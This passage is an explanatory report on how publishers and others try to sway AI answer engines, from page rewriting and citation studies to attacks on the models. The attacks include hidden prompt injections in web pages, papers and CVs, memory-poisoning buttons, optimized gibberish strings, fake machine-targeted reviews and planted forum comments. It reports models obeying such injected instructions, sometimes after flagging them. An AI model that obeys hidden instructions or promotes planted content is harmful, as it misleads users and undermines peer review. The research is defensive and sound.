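| None | 19.3% | 19.4% | 0 | 56.6% |
| Quotations | 27.2% | 23.1% | 0.00 | 59.0% |
| Statistics | 25.2% | 19.9% | −0.53 | 60.5% |
| Better fluency | 24.7% | 23.7% | 0.03 | 60.6% |
| References | 24.6% | 21.5% | 0.03 | 60.5% |
| Simpler language | 22.0% | 20.9% | 0.02 | 71.1% |
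| Keyword stuffing | 17.7% | 18.1% | not tested | 62.4% |

Most of the gains in visibility persist on the newer model but are smaller. Quotations, the best method in the original study, made a page only slightly more likely to be cited. Keyword stuffing, the worst method in that study, increased the likelihood of citation more than quotations did. The studies therefore disagree in good part because they measured different things, although they also used different models and documents.

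A publisher who wants visitors needs the link, so the citation rate matters most. A campaign group that wants its argument to appear in answers might care more about the word count. Neither should rely on these exact figures, because GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku are several generations old. Results for particular topics are even less reliable. Aggarwal and colleagues found that adding statistics worked especially well for debate questions, but in C-SEO Bench it lowered a document's ranking on such questions by 0.80 places.

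### Comparing pages on the same website

In all these experiments the researchers handed the page to the model, so none of the results above show whether a live engine would have found it. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) studied live engines. From June 24 to September 21, 2026, the researchers sent 651 questions about home internet service in the US to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day through their developer interfaces (APIs). They collected 143,249 answers with 396,188 citations. A smaller set of 55 questions covered a niche market, software that helps building and engineering firms write business proposals.

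GEO consultants often advise publishers to add a block of frequently asked questions (FAQ). Pages with an FAQ block had 18.1% more citations than pages without one, but this may be because FAQ blocks are more common on websites that engines cite often anyway. On the quarter of websites with the most citations, 43% of pages had an FAQ block, compared with 23% on the quarter with the fewest.

Comparing pages with and without FAQ blocks can mislead if heavily cited sites use the blocks more often. Suppose a large website has 100 pages with 20 citations each, a small one has 100 pages with 5 citations each, and FAQ blocks have no effect on citations. If 43 of the large site's pages and 23 of the small site's pages have an FAQ block, pages with a block would average 14.8 citations and pages without one would average 11.4. The blocks would seem to increase citations by 30%, even though adding one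 to a page would not change its count.

Chen and Koudas avoided this trap by comparing each page only with other pages on the same website. Their model is:

log₂(1 + citations) = *α* + *β* × page features + error

Each website has its own *α*, which accounts for everything its pages have in common, such as a famous brand or a trusted domain. The effect of a feature, *β*, is therefore estimated only from differences between pages on the same site. The sample had 12,038 pages on 1,120 websites.

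| Practice | Extra citations, across websites | Extra citations, within a website |
|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Machine-readable labels (schema.org markup) | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster loading, per standard deviation | +11.7% | −1.1% |

All the effects across websites are statistically significant, but none of the effects within a website are. FAQ blocks followed the same pattern in the niche market, with 22.5% more citations across websites and 1.9% fewer within a website.

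Pages that closely matched the questions people ask were cited more. Because the researchers tried fourteen features, some of which could look important by chance, they accepted a feature only if it passed five statistical tests. Two features passed on the full sample. A page whose best paragraph matched the questions better by one standard deviation (roughly the difference between an average page and one that beats 84% of pages) had 15.5% more citations. The figure for a better-matching title was 14.1%, or 26.4% in the niche market. The title effect appeared on Gemini and Perplexity but not on ChatGPT. The best-matching paragraph typically came 45% of the way down the page.

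These results are associations. A company may give its clearest titles to the pages it also updates and promotes most, and comparing pages within a website does not control for those differences.

### Replaying the search

An answer shows which pages the engine cited but not which ones it found and didn't cite. To see the uncited pages, Chen and Koudas sent the 651 home internet questions to the same ChatGPT and Gemini models another 13 times. For ChatGPT, the API also returned each search the model wrote and a ranked list of the pages it found.

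ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. All 22,315 pages that it cited had appeared in its own search results. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its list but only 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20. Part of this advantage comes from the order itself. In a separate experiment, the model behind ChatGPT received the same eight sources in different orders. It cited a source in 60% of answers when the source came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such preference.

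The researchers then used the replay to predict how many times ChatGPT had cited each page during the 90 days. How often a page appeared in the searches and how often it reached the top five explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while all the page features together explained 2.8%. In the niche market the figures were 30% and 10.0%, but that sample was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

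Content still matters, despite this result. Retrieval comes immediately before citation, so it should predict citations better than anything on the page does, and a page's content helps determine whether the engine retrieves it. The main sample also includes only pages that at least one engine had already cited. Chen and Koudas separately compared 4,513 cited and 5,262 uncited pages on internet providers' websites. The odds of being cited at all were 11.9 times as high for each one-standard-deviation increase in how well a page's best paragraph matched the questions. Matching the questions seems to get a page considered, but it is a weak predictor of how often an engine will then choose it.

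Much of what determines retrieval is outside a publisher's control. ChatGPT wrote new searches for every answer, and two runs on the same day shared only 2.7% of their search terms and 15% of their cited pages. Of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 for the same searches, although about half of their websites appeared there. This weakens Puerto and colleagues' case for traditional SEO. A high position in the list the model reads is valuable, but ranking high on Google may not get a page there.

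Even a page that is cited often may not stay that way for long. The researchers divided the 90 days into two-week periods and measured how much of the variation in citations among pages of the same website was shared between any two periods. For ChatGPT, periods two weeks apart shared 40% of the variation, and periods ten weeks apart shared 14%.

What the model remembers about brands also affects its searches and recommendations. When ChatGPT's model would have recommended a brand without searching, it included a brand name in its searches 67% of the time, compared with 11% otherwise. For 46% of the brands it mentioned unprompted, no page it cited contained the brand's name. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model product descriptions with randomly assigned brand names. One description reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another, even though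 the researchers stated in the prompt that the names carried no information.

Chen and Koudas run the monitoring platform that collected the answers, and the questions were written for organizations that use it. They also tested small, cheap models through APIs, which may behave differently from the apps that most people use. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, checked for such a difference by reading the data that ChatGPT's own website sends during a search. They ran 80 questions 20 times each on two versions of ChatGPT, and asked the same questions through Google and OpenAI's API. Google and the API together found only 28.3% of the pages that one version cited and 26.2% of those that the other cited, though they found about half of the cited websites. Repeating questions through an API is therefore a poor guide to which exact pages ChatGPT's users will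 see.

However, the broad pattern was similar on ChatGPT's website. Pages that turned up in more of the repeated searches were more likely to be cited. In the searches Jiang and colleagues could see, neither version ever searched for the user's exact words. For questions in Chinese, more than two-thirds of runs searched only in English, which probably puts Chinese-language pages at a disadvantage however well they are written.

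### Software that learns what an engine prefers

Publishers can use software to work out which rewrites will be effective. Wu and colleagues built such a system, called AutoGEO. For each question, a language model compares the page that contributed most to the answer with the page that contributed least and explains the difference. AutoGEO condenses thousands of these explanations into a short list of rules, such as covering all the main aspects of a topic. A language model then rewrites pages to follow the rules. The researchers also trained a small model to do the rewriting at less than 1% of the cost, rewarding it for increasing visibility, following the rules and keeping the original meaning.

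On an engine using Gemini, AutoGEO raised a page's visibility from 20.2% to 43.8% for research questions and from 18.3% to 34.1% for shopping questions. The best older rewrites reached 27.8% and 23.0%. The rules were mostly the same for Gemini, GPT and Claude, but those for research and shopping had only about 35% in common. Research pages did better with explanations of causes, and shopping pages with step-by-step advice.

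Answer quality mostly held up. For research questions on the Gemini engine, answers covered slightly more of the expected points than before, and their citations were slightly more accurate. But on the Claude engine, citation precision, which reflects how well the cited pages support the answer, fell from 96.5% to 85.0%. All the tests gave the model the same five pages before and after, so the gains don't include any effect on retrieval.

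When Tian and colleagues tested AutoGEO, which rewrites pages using general rules, it raised the average citation rate from 56.6% to 68.8% but did worse than no rewriting on five of ten topics. Such rules can damage a page that was already doing well. The researchers' own system, AgentGEO, compares an uncited page with a cited one to find out what went wrong, then edits only the part that seems responsible. It raised the citation rate to 79.5% while changing about 5% of the text. In a test on ChatGPT, the citation rate rose from 39% to 48%, but the researchers had to tell ChatGPT to open the pages. Their measure of how similar the edited pages were to the originals doesn't show whether the added details were true.

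Some optimizers choose a page's general properties before its wording. FeatGEO, which Liu and Xu (2026) present in *Think Before Writing*, chooses a combination of structure, content and language, then has a model write the page to match. It raised pages' visibility on three engines without lowering content quality. Liu and Xu found that citations depended more on the content of the whole document than on isolated wording changes.

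*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng et al., 2026) presents CORE, a method for shopping recommendations that is closer to manipulation. The researchers took 3,000 products in 15 categories, collected the top ten Amazon search results for each, and tried to promote whichever product came last. A language model wrote text promoting that product, and the system added it to the product's description, checked the new ranking and revised the text until the product rose. The last product never reached the top five without the added text, but the best version of the text put it first in 80.3% of cases, averaged over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3.

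The two most effective kinds of text were a reasoned comparison with the alternatives and an imitation customer review. The comparison could be honest if its facts were true, but the imitation is a fake review written for a machine, since it describes a purchase that nobody made. Unlike ordinary sellers, CORE could keep testing its text against the same question and the same nine competitors.

Jin and colleagues judged CORE by the product's rank and the fluency of the added text. Neither measures whether shoppers got a good recommendation, and shoppers have little reason to trust a ranking if CORE can usually lift the last of ten products to first place regardless of the product's merits. This research already has a commercial use. The project's web page, *Controlling Output Rankings in Generative Engines for LLM-based Search*, links to TopCited.AI, a GEO platform that grew out of the lab's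 work.

### Which evidence models believe

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied which pages persuade a model, not which ones it cites. They collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages arguing for each answer. They then gave a model one paragraph from each side, showing each pair in both orders to control for position. A paragraph's "win rate" is the share of these pairings in which the model agreed with it.

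The researchers also edited the paragraphs to see what would change the win rate. Adding a first line saying the text was about the question made a paragraph substantially more convincing, even though the line added no evidence. Scientific references, a more confident tone and extra information had little effect or made paragraphs slightly less convincing. This fits the results for rewriting. References may lead a model to write more about a page, as in the original GEO experiment, without making its answer favor the page's position.

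Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and other source details, so the models could not consider who had published a paragraph. The researchers also told the models to use only the text provided. The models included GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and an early version of Claude, which are now very old.

Chen and Koudas tested part of this question on 2026 models. They gave the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini fixed facts about five products, with one excerpt from an outside publisher for each, and either showed or hid the names of the brands and publishers. Compared with the normal variation between two answers to an identical prompt, showing the publishers' names changed the rankings 1.3 times as much for ChatGPT and 1.6 times as much for Gemini. Showing the brands' names changed them 2.1 and 3.3 times as much as that variation. The publisher's name still had little effect on how the small models in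 this experiment ranked products, but the brand's name had a clear effect. The experiment did not test whether references or tone have become more persuasive since 2024.

### What an honest publisher can gain

Honest publishers can gain the most by adding information that people want and their pages lack. Tian and colleagues examined 949 pairs of pages where an engine had found both for a question but cited only one. In 65.5% of cases, the uncited page didn't properly address the question. For example, a page about UK tax dates doesn't help someone asking about US deadlines. In another 23.6%, the engine couldn't read the page properly, often because the text depended on scripts or was buried in menus and notices. Poor presentation of relevant information accounted for only 5.4%. That figure may be too low, because the researchers assigned each page to the first problem they found and checked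 presentation late. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that most pages need better prose.

For the antivirus maker, this means stating the price per device, the number of devices covered and the systems supported, in the words office managers use. A product name alone makes a poor title. These changes also help human readers, and they pass all four of Martinez's tests if the facts are true.

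Such edits can make a page more likely to be retrieved as well as more likely to be cited. In one of Tian and colleagues' experiments, each page competed with 50 others for ten places in the material the model read. AgentGEO's edits raised the share of searches in which the page won a place from 51.7% to 67.4%. Among pages that won a place, the citation rate rose only from 85.2% to 89.4%, so most of the improvement came from retrieval. However, the test used a simple word-matching search, and ChatGPT's ranking seems to depend more on meaning.

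On live engines, the likely gain from better wording is modest. If a page gets 20 citations in 90 days, the association Chen and Koudas found would imply about 23 for a page with a better-matching paragraph. Citations vary so much from day to day that a publisher would have to repeat the same questions for weeks to notice the difference. There is no good evidence that adding FAQ blocks or summary boxes earns citations, though they may still be useful to readers.

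Rewriting a page also can't give its publisher a reputation it lacks. When Tian and colleagues expanded a university's page about its machine learning course, the engine still cited Coursera, a large online course company, for a question about the best courses. They attribute this to the engine's preference for established sources, which no edit to the page could overcome.

Other people's pages may matter more than a publisher's own. In 2025, Chen, Koudas and two colleagues reported that AI engines strongly preferred independent coverage to brands' own websites. The 2026 data are more mixed. In answers about home internet, providers' own sites received 64% of ChatGPT's citations but only 17% of Gemini's. When ChatGPT cited an outside page that named a little-known vendor in the niche software market, the odds that its answer also named the vendor were almost 40 times higher, compared with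 about four times higher for the large internet providers. A small company can't honestly write independent coverage of itself, but it can earn some with a good product.

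## Instructions addressed to the model inside web pages, papers and CVs

Interested parties can rewrite a page to give the model better, or apparently better, material to quote. They can also use prompt injection, which means putting commands to the model in the content instead of trying to persuade it. For example, a command might tell an answer engine to recommend one antivirus product, or an AI evaluator to give a paper a high score.

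### Why a model may obey a web page

Before the model answers, the system's software joins the operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved pages into one text. The model reads all of it in the same way and predicts what should come next. Labels may mark where a web page begins and ends, and training can teach a model to give some parts more weight than others, but a sentence in the page can still influence the model as an instruction would. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, trace the weakness to this mixing, because many applications cannot reliably keep instructions and data apart. Security researchers call the attack "indirect" when the command arrives in content the model reads rather than in what the user types.

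Most injections take little skill. The writer adds a sentence telling the model to drop its task and do something else, and hides it from human readers, for example by using white letters on a white background or tiny type. More elaborate versions imitate the formatting of the system's own messages, so that the model may treat the page as finished and the text that follows as coming from the operator. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) dates the threat's prominence to March 2023, when the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information.

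### The first experiments on product recommendations

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested whether sellers could use text on web pages to make a model favor their products over competitors' products. They coined the term "preference manipulation attack" for this tactic, which may or may not involve an explicit instruction. They built 50 web pages for invented cameras, books and news, added hidden instructions to some, and asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity for recommendations.

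In one test, Bing recommended two similar invented cameras every time when neither camera's page contained a hidden instruction. With an instruction on the first camera's page, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the second. The first camera's rate was already 100%, so its advantage came entirely from Bing recommending the second less often. In another test, an invented camera competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. The instruction raised the invented camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%.

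The researchers also attacked plugins, outside tools that a model can call, by changing the descriptions the model reads when choosing between them. GPT-4 and Claude 3 had to choose between competing plugins for news or flight schedules. An attack made a plugin up to 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as a comparable competitor. Wildly exaggerated claims in the description worked even without an instruction to the model, but mild praise did not.

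The invented pages ranked too low to appear in ordinary searches, so the researchers told the engines to search only their own site. They report that attacks also worked with more general questions, but a real seller would have found this harder because the page would first have to be retrieved. When several sellers attacked at once, they were worse off as a group. Microsoft acknowledged the problem after the researchers disclosed it in March 2024 and said it was building further protections.

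Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, used a computer to find the text. Their "strategic text sequence" is a string of words and symbols, mostly gibberish to a person, that a seller adds to a product's listing. The search for it tries to minimize this quantity:

loss = −ln *P*(the answer begins with the target product, given the full prompt)

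The loss is 3.9 if the model gives a 2% chance to an answer that puts the target first, and 0.1 if it gives a 90% chance. The program starts with a string of asterisks. In each round it picks one position in the string, uses the model's weights to calculate which replacements would probably reduce the loss, and swaps one in.

The experiment used an open model, Llama-2, and a catalog of ten invented coffee machines. When a simulated customer asked for an affordable machine, the model at first almost never suggested a particular $199 one. After 100 rounds of optimizing the string, that machine came first. The researchers then compared 200 answers with the string and 200 without it, and found that the machine was usually the top recommendation when the string was included.

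However, the string was less reliable when the researchers shuffled the ten products. It improved the expensive machine's rank in about 40% of cases and made no difference in most of the rest. A second string, written for an $89 machine that normally came second, helped about as often as it hurt. Shuffling the products during the optimization as well made both strings more reliable. A seller could not run this optimization on a closed commercial model, because it requires the model's weights. Strings optimized on one model sometimes work on others, but Kumar and Lakkaraju did not test whether theirs did.

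### What is on the live web

Neither experiment shows whether anyone does this outside a laboratory. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and added results from two services that scan internet servers. They then reviewed the matches to exclude articles and tutorials about injections. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, and about 87% of the injections were invisible to a human visitor.

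| Apparent aim | Injections | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it from reusing content or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Some injections have more than one aim, and only about a tenth try to promote anything. A few websites can account for a large share of these promotional injections. A single site accounted for 541 of the 542 attempts to force the model to cite a page. The counts are minimums because the search relied on known English phrases in text and missed unusual wording.

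The researchers then tested 100 of these injections on 13 models, presenting each page in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the injected instructions 3.9% of the time when they received the page as plain text, and 1.1% or less when they received its code or a structured snapshot. Code can reveal that a passage is hidden, which is lost when the page is converted to plain text. Part of the difference arose because the code was often too long for a model to process.

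Small models followed 8.0% of the injections in plain text. Closed-source models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, followed 5 of 800 (0.6%) across all formats. These rates may understate the risk from injections that reach the model, since plain text omits many of them. In six cases, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it.

Google ran a similar scan and found injections meant to make AI assistants promote one business over others. At least one seemed to come from an automated SEO product. Google judged most of what it found unsophisticated. It also reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, but that category covers data theft and sabotage, so the figure doesn't measure growth in promotional injections.

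### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Many AI assistants now keep notes about their users from one conversation to the next. Interested parties can use these notes to influence answers to future questions. Microsoft (2026) named this practice "AI recommendation poisoning".

Suppose an office manager reads an antivirus maker's blog and clicks a button offering an AI summary. The button opens her usual AI assistant with a message already filled in. The message contains a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the maker as a trusted source on security. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may use the saved note weeks later when she asks which antivirus product to buy.

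Here the instruction is in the user's own message, so teaching a model to distrust commands in web pages would not stop it. The model also can't treat every such instruction as suspect, because users do ask their assistants to remember things.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 real companies, including health services, financial sites and a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts were meant to store whole passages of advertising copy. Companies can copy the technique with free software that adds the buttons to a website. The software's promoters call it an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

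Microsoft found many attempts but did not publish a success rate. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behavior previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud provider is invented. Users can check for such notes in most assistants, which let them view and delete stored information.

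### Hidden prompts in research papers

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a site where authors post manuscripts, often before peer review. Lin searched for the same phrases and found 18 such papers. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the review, with impressive strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. The wording was often identical, so authors had probably copied it from one another.

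Lin also searched four other preprint sites and published papers, and found no such prompts. But authors can insert a prompt for the review and delete it before the paper becomes public, so the 18 papers may be only the ones whose authors forgot to delete it.

One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the prompt as a trap for lazy reviewers who hand their work to AI, often against the rules. Lin rejects this defense because a real trap would contain a neutral or absurd instruction that exposed the reviewer without benefiting the author. A request for praise is also a poor trap because a favorable review looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Lin classes the practice as a "questionable research practice", a category less serious than misconduct, and argues that the concealment and self-serving content justify the label whatever the author intended.

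Whether the prompts work is less clear than the scandal suggested. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested simple injections on papers from ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference, and reached acceptance rates of up to 100%. But many of the models already accepted more than 95% of papers without any injection, so the injections could barely raise the rate.

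In *Publish to Perish*, Collu and colleagues (2025) found the same ceiling effect when they tested a prompt that authors had used in practice. Without the prompt, the model already rated the two test papers 8.3 and 8 on average. With it, the model still listed weaknesses despite being told not to. In Lin's own tests, hidden prompts made no difference when the user had explicitly asked for criticism.

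Other experiments found larger effects. Lin cites a 2024 study by Ye and colleagues in which injected text raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99. An author can also refine the prompt. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) tested a prompt on a stand-in AI reviewer, had a model improve it, and repeated this until the paper under review scored 10. The refined prompts raised scores more reliably than fixed ones. The effect therefore depends heavily on how generous the reviewing model already is, what the human reviewer asks it to do, and how much effort the author puts into the prompt.

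Hidden prompts had reached published papers by November 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026). Taylor & Francis retracted an article in a biomechanics journal after its five authors confirmed that they had inserted hidden instructions for an AI reviewer, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). In August 2026, a story on Techdirt's *prompt injection* page described a litigant without a lawyer who hid prompt injections in court filings, then hid more after getting caught.

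### Conferences set traps of their own

Conferences disagree about how much AI belongs in peer review. In 2026, the AAAI conference gave every paper an AI-written review, without a score, alongside the human reviews. That year, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let reviewers say which of two policies they would accept. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews.

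*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML then enforced the ban with prompt injection. The organizers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, telling any model that read it to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs, so a reviewer would be very unlikely to use the right pair by chance. They put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person checked every match.

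This was the kind of neutral trap that Lin had said an honest author would set. It caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use a language model. Many of them had to review because they had submitted papers. ICML rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers, regardless of the papers' quality.

The trap mostly catches people who upload the PDF and paste in the result. A reviewer can evade it by removing the instruction or rewriting the text, and the method was public knowledge for almost all of the review period. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of reviewers under the ban who answered an anonymous survey afterward admitted to using a language model. The respondents may not be typical, but the figure suggests that the trap missed many violations.

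NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also used hidden prompts to catch AI-written reviews in 2026, and The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes the backlash. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, saw the hidden text when he converted his assigned PDFs to Word files. He initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had added the text, but withdrew the objection after finding the same thing in a second paper. Other reviewers may have penalized authors without learning that the conference had added the text. Auer also objects to treating reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, says researchers there overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of pasted AI reviews.

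### Hidden text in CVs

Job applicants have hidden white text in CVs to influence automated screening, but there is far less evidence about this than about papers. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 injections promoting a job candidate, on 40 pages across 23 websites, and 17 of them specifically addressed AI systems. Most applicants send their CVs directly to employers, where a scan of the public web can't find them, so the count gives almost no idea of how common the practice is. It also doesn't show whether any of the injections led to an interview.

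The experiments on web pages and papers offer only indirect guidance about CVs. A screening tool that reduces each CV to plain text would discard the clues that an instruction is hidden, and a small, cheap model would be more likely to obey it. A tool that scores every applicant against a strict list of criteria might be harder to sway, as the AI reviewers were when Lin asked them for criticism. Applicants also risk being caught, because selecting all the text in a document can reveal white letters.

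Khodayari and colleagues found that employers also hide instructions in application forms to expose applicants who let an AI agent apply for them.

### What newer models still follow

Plain commands to recommend a product now work much less well than they did on Bing in 2024. In the most detailed recent comparison, *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tested two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked for ranked lists of restaurants, hotels and tours, and saved the web pages the models found. For both models, Sonnet 5 then edited one page to promote a business that was missing from the list or at the bottom of it, with up to 20 attempts at each technique. In 160 answers based on the unedited pages, the business never came first.

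The researchers measured success by how far the business rose:

rank gain = (starting rank − best rank reached) / (length of list − 1)

The maximum is 1. A business missing from a list of five counts as sixth, so moving up to third is a gain of (6 − 3)/4 = 0.75. The table compares instructions to the model with plain claims, such as that the business is the best in the city. Base64 is a standard code that turns text into letters and digits that people can't easily read.

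| Text added to the page | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, visible | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Claim, visible | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Instruction, in a link or image label | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Claim, in a link or image label | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Instruction, in a label and in Base64 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Claim, in a label and in Base64 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Sonnet 5 almost completely ignored the instructions and sometimes warned the user about them, naming the page they came from. But it accepted visible claims nearly as readily as Haiku did. Each figure comes from only two to six trials, with two questions and one company's models, so small differences mean little. The researchers also supplied the saved pages directly, and a live search might have dropped them. Still, claims swayed Sonnet 5 far more than instructions did, and SearchGEO, another 2026 test, also found that hidden instructions almost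 never worked.

The ICML trap seems to contradict this. When its organizers tested leading models in early 2026, most followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. This is probably because using two odd phrases doesn't conflict with writing a review, whereas an order to put one hotel first conflicts with the user's request for the best hotels. Models may also give more weight to a document the user uploads than to a page found in a search. Neither study tested these explanations, but if the first is right, models could follow a small, harmless-looking request even when they ignore an order to recommend a product.

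Google does not consider indirect prompt injection a problem that a company can solve once and then move on from (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). Even a model that ignored every hidden command could still be swayed by flattering text that contains no command. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reports that rewording a paper's abstract, without changing the science, raised its rating by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. The rewrite took about five minutes and cost about a dollar, and an editor would struggle to tell it from ordinary polishing.

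## Planted forum posts, forged authority and false agreement

Interested parties can sway a model without giving it instructions by planting what looks like evidence, such as a forum comment, a study or several reviews that agree. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, call this manipulation of the "evidence layer". Training can teach a model to refuse commands in web pages, but a false review contains no command. The model also can't ignore all reviews, because the user wants to know what other people recommend.

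Agreement between sources is especially useful to a manipulator because it is normally good evidence. Suppose an office manager thinks an unfamiliar antivirus product has a 10% chance of being among the best, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that an honest reviewer is three times as likely to praise a good product as a poor one. Each independent favorable review then multiplies the odds by three:

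odds after *n* reviews = (1/9) × 3^*n*

One review raises the chance to 25%, and three raise it to 75%. But if the antivirus maker wrote all three, it would have praised the product however bad it was, so the reviews are no evidence of quality and the chance is still 10%. A reader who believes three different people wrote them ends up at 75%. Language models don't necessarily calculate anything like this, but the example shows what a manipulator gains by hiding that several sources share an origin.

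### The same editable pages

A planted comment can affect an answer only if the answer engine retrieves the page that contains it. Zhang and colleagues, whose antivirus questions led to some of the same user-written pages, measured how often answer engines retrieve such pages on other topics.

Their 176 questions cover 11 topics, such as canceling Comcast's internet service or choosing a cryptocurrency. A model reworded each starting question ten times, varying its formality, urgency and detail. The researchers chose topics where people often seek advice in forums and where manipulation might be profitable, so the results don't represent web searches in general.

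They ran the questions through the three open deep-research systems described earlier and two commercial ones. The commercial systems show only the pages they cite.

| System | User-generated share of retrieved pages | User-generated share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| STORM | 18.7% | 18.6% |
| OmniThink | 23.4% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | not visible | 12.1% |
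| OpenAI Deep Research | not visible | 0.4% |

Reddit supplied more than half of the user-generated pages retrieved by each of the three open systems. STORM retrieved 163 user-generated pages for more than one question in the same cluster of related questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. Gemini cited 102 user-generated pages for more than one question in a cluster, and every cluster had at least one such page. Some topics offered far fewer pages to target. For weight-loss supplements, the three open systems together had only one recurring user-generated page.

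OpenAI's system cited three user-generated pages in 748 citations. It may retrieve few such pages, or it may read them and cite something else. A page can influence an answer without being cited, so the low figure doesn't prove that the system is safe from planted comments.

### From a planted comment to a mention

Zhang and colleagues placed their own software between each open system and its search engine, which let them alter search results without changing the live web. The software added a short sentence promoting an invented product or business to the end of a chosen page's snippet, but only when the system retrieved that page. Posting fake comments on Reddit would have been the most direct test, but the researchers considered that unethical.

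The chance of success has two parts:

*P*(mention) = *P*(exposure) × *P*(mention, given exposure)

With one altered page per topic, STORM retrieved that page 76.2% of the time (exposure), and 48.6% of the resulting reports named the invented product (a mention). Overall, about 37% of its reports named the product (0.762 × 0.486).

| System | Exposure | Mention, given exposure | Mention, all reports |
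|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The 38–51% in the middle column is the mention rate among reports exposed to the planted text, although the paper's abstract gives it as the share of reports that cite that text. Altering one page got the product named in 22–37% of all reports. Altering three pages per topic raised this to 33–46%, mostly because the systems were more likely to retrieve at least one altered page.

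Success also depended on the topic. When exposed, STORM named an invented roadside assistance company in every report and an invented cryptocurrency in none. The researchers suspect that models are more skeptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. For antivirus software, the rate after exposure ranged from 20% on OmniThink to 60% on STORM. Each topic had only 11 to 33 questions, so these figures are rough.

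The test favored the manipulator in two ways. The researchers picked the page that each system had retrieved most often in earlier runs of the same questions. They also assumed that the search engine would show the planted sentence in its snippet, although it might choose any part of a long thread. The second assumption mattered less than one might expect. When the systems received complete Reddit threads with a planted passage of about 130 words at the very end, exposed reports still named the product 30% to 53% of the time, even though the passage made up at most 4% of the text retrieved.

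Other limits are harder to judge. One old model, GPT-4o mini, wrote all the reports, and the researchers didn't test how long a planted comment would stay up before a moderator deleted it.

The researchers were particularly worried about health questions, so they ran another test on 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about supplements and other compounds with little evidence behind them. Co-STORM was exposed to the planted text 99 times and named an invented compound in 46 of those reports, or 10% of all 460 questions. The questions were more varied than in the main test, so one page reached fewer of them. The reports that mentioned an invented compound did not always recommend it. One said only that some users had switched to the compound for better results, but even that could lead a reader to look for it.

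### Peptide sellers on Reddit

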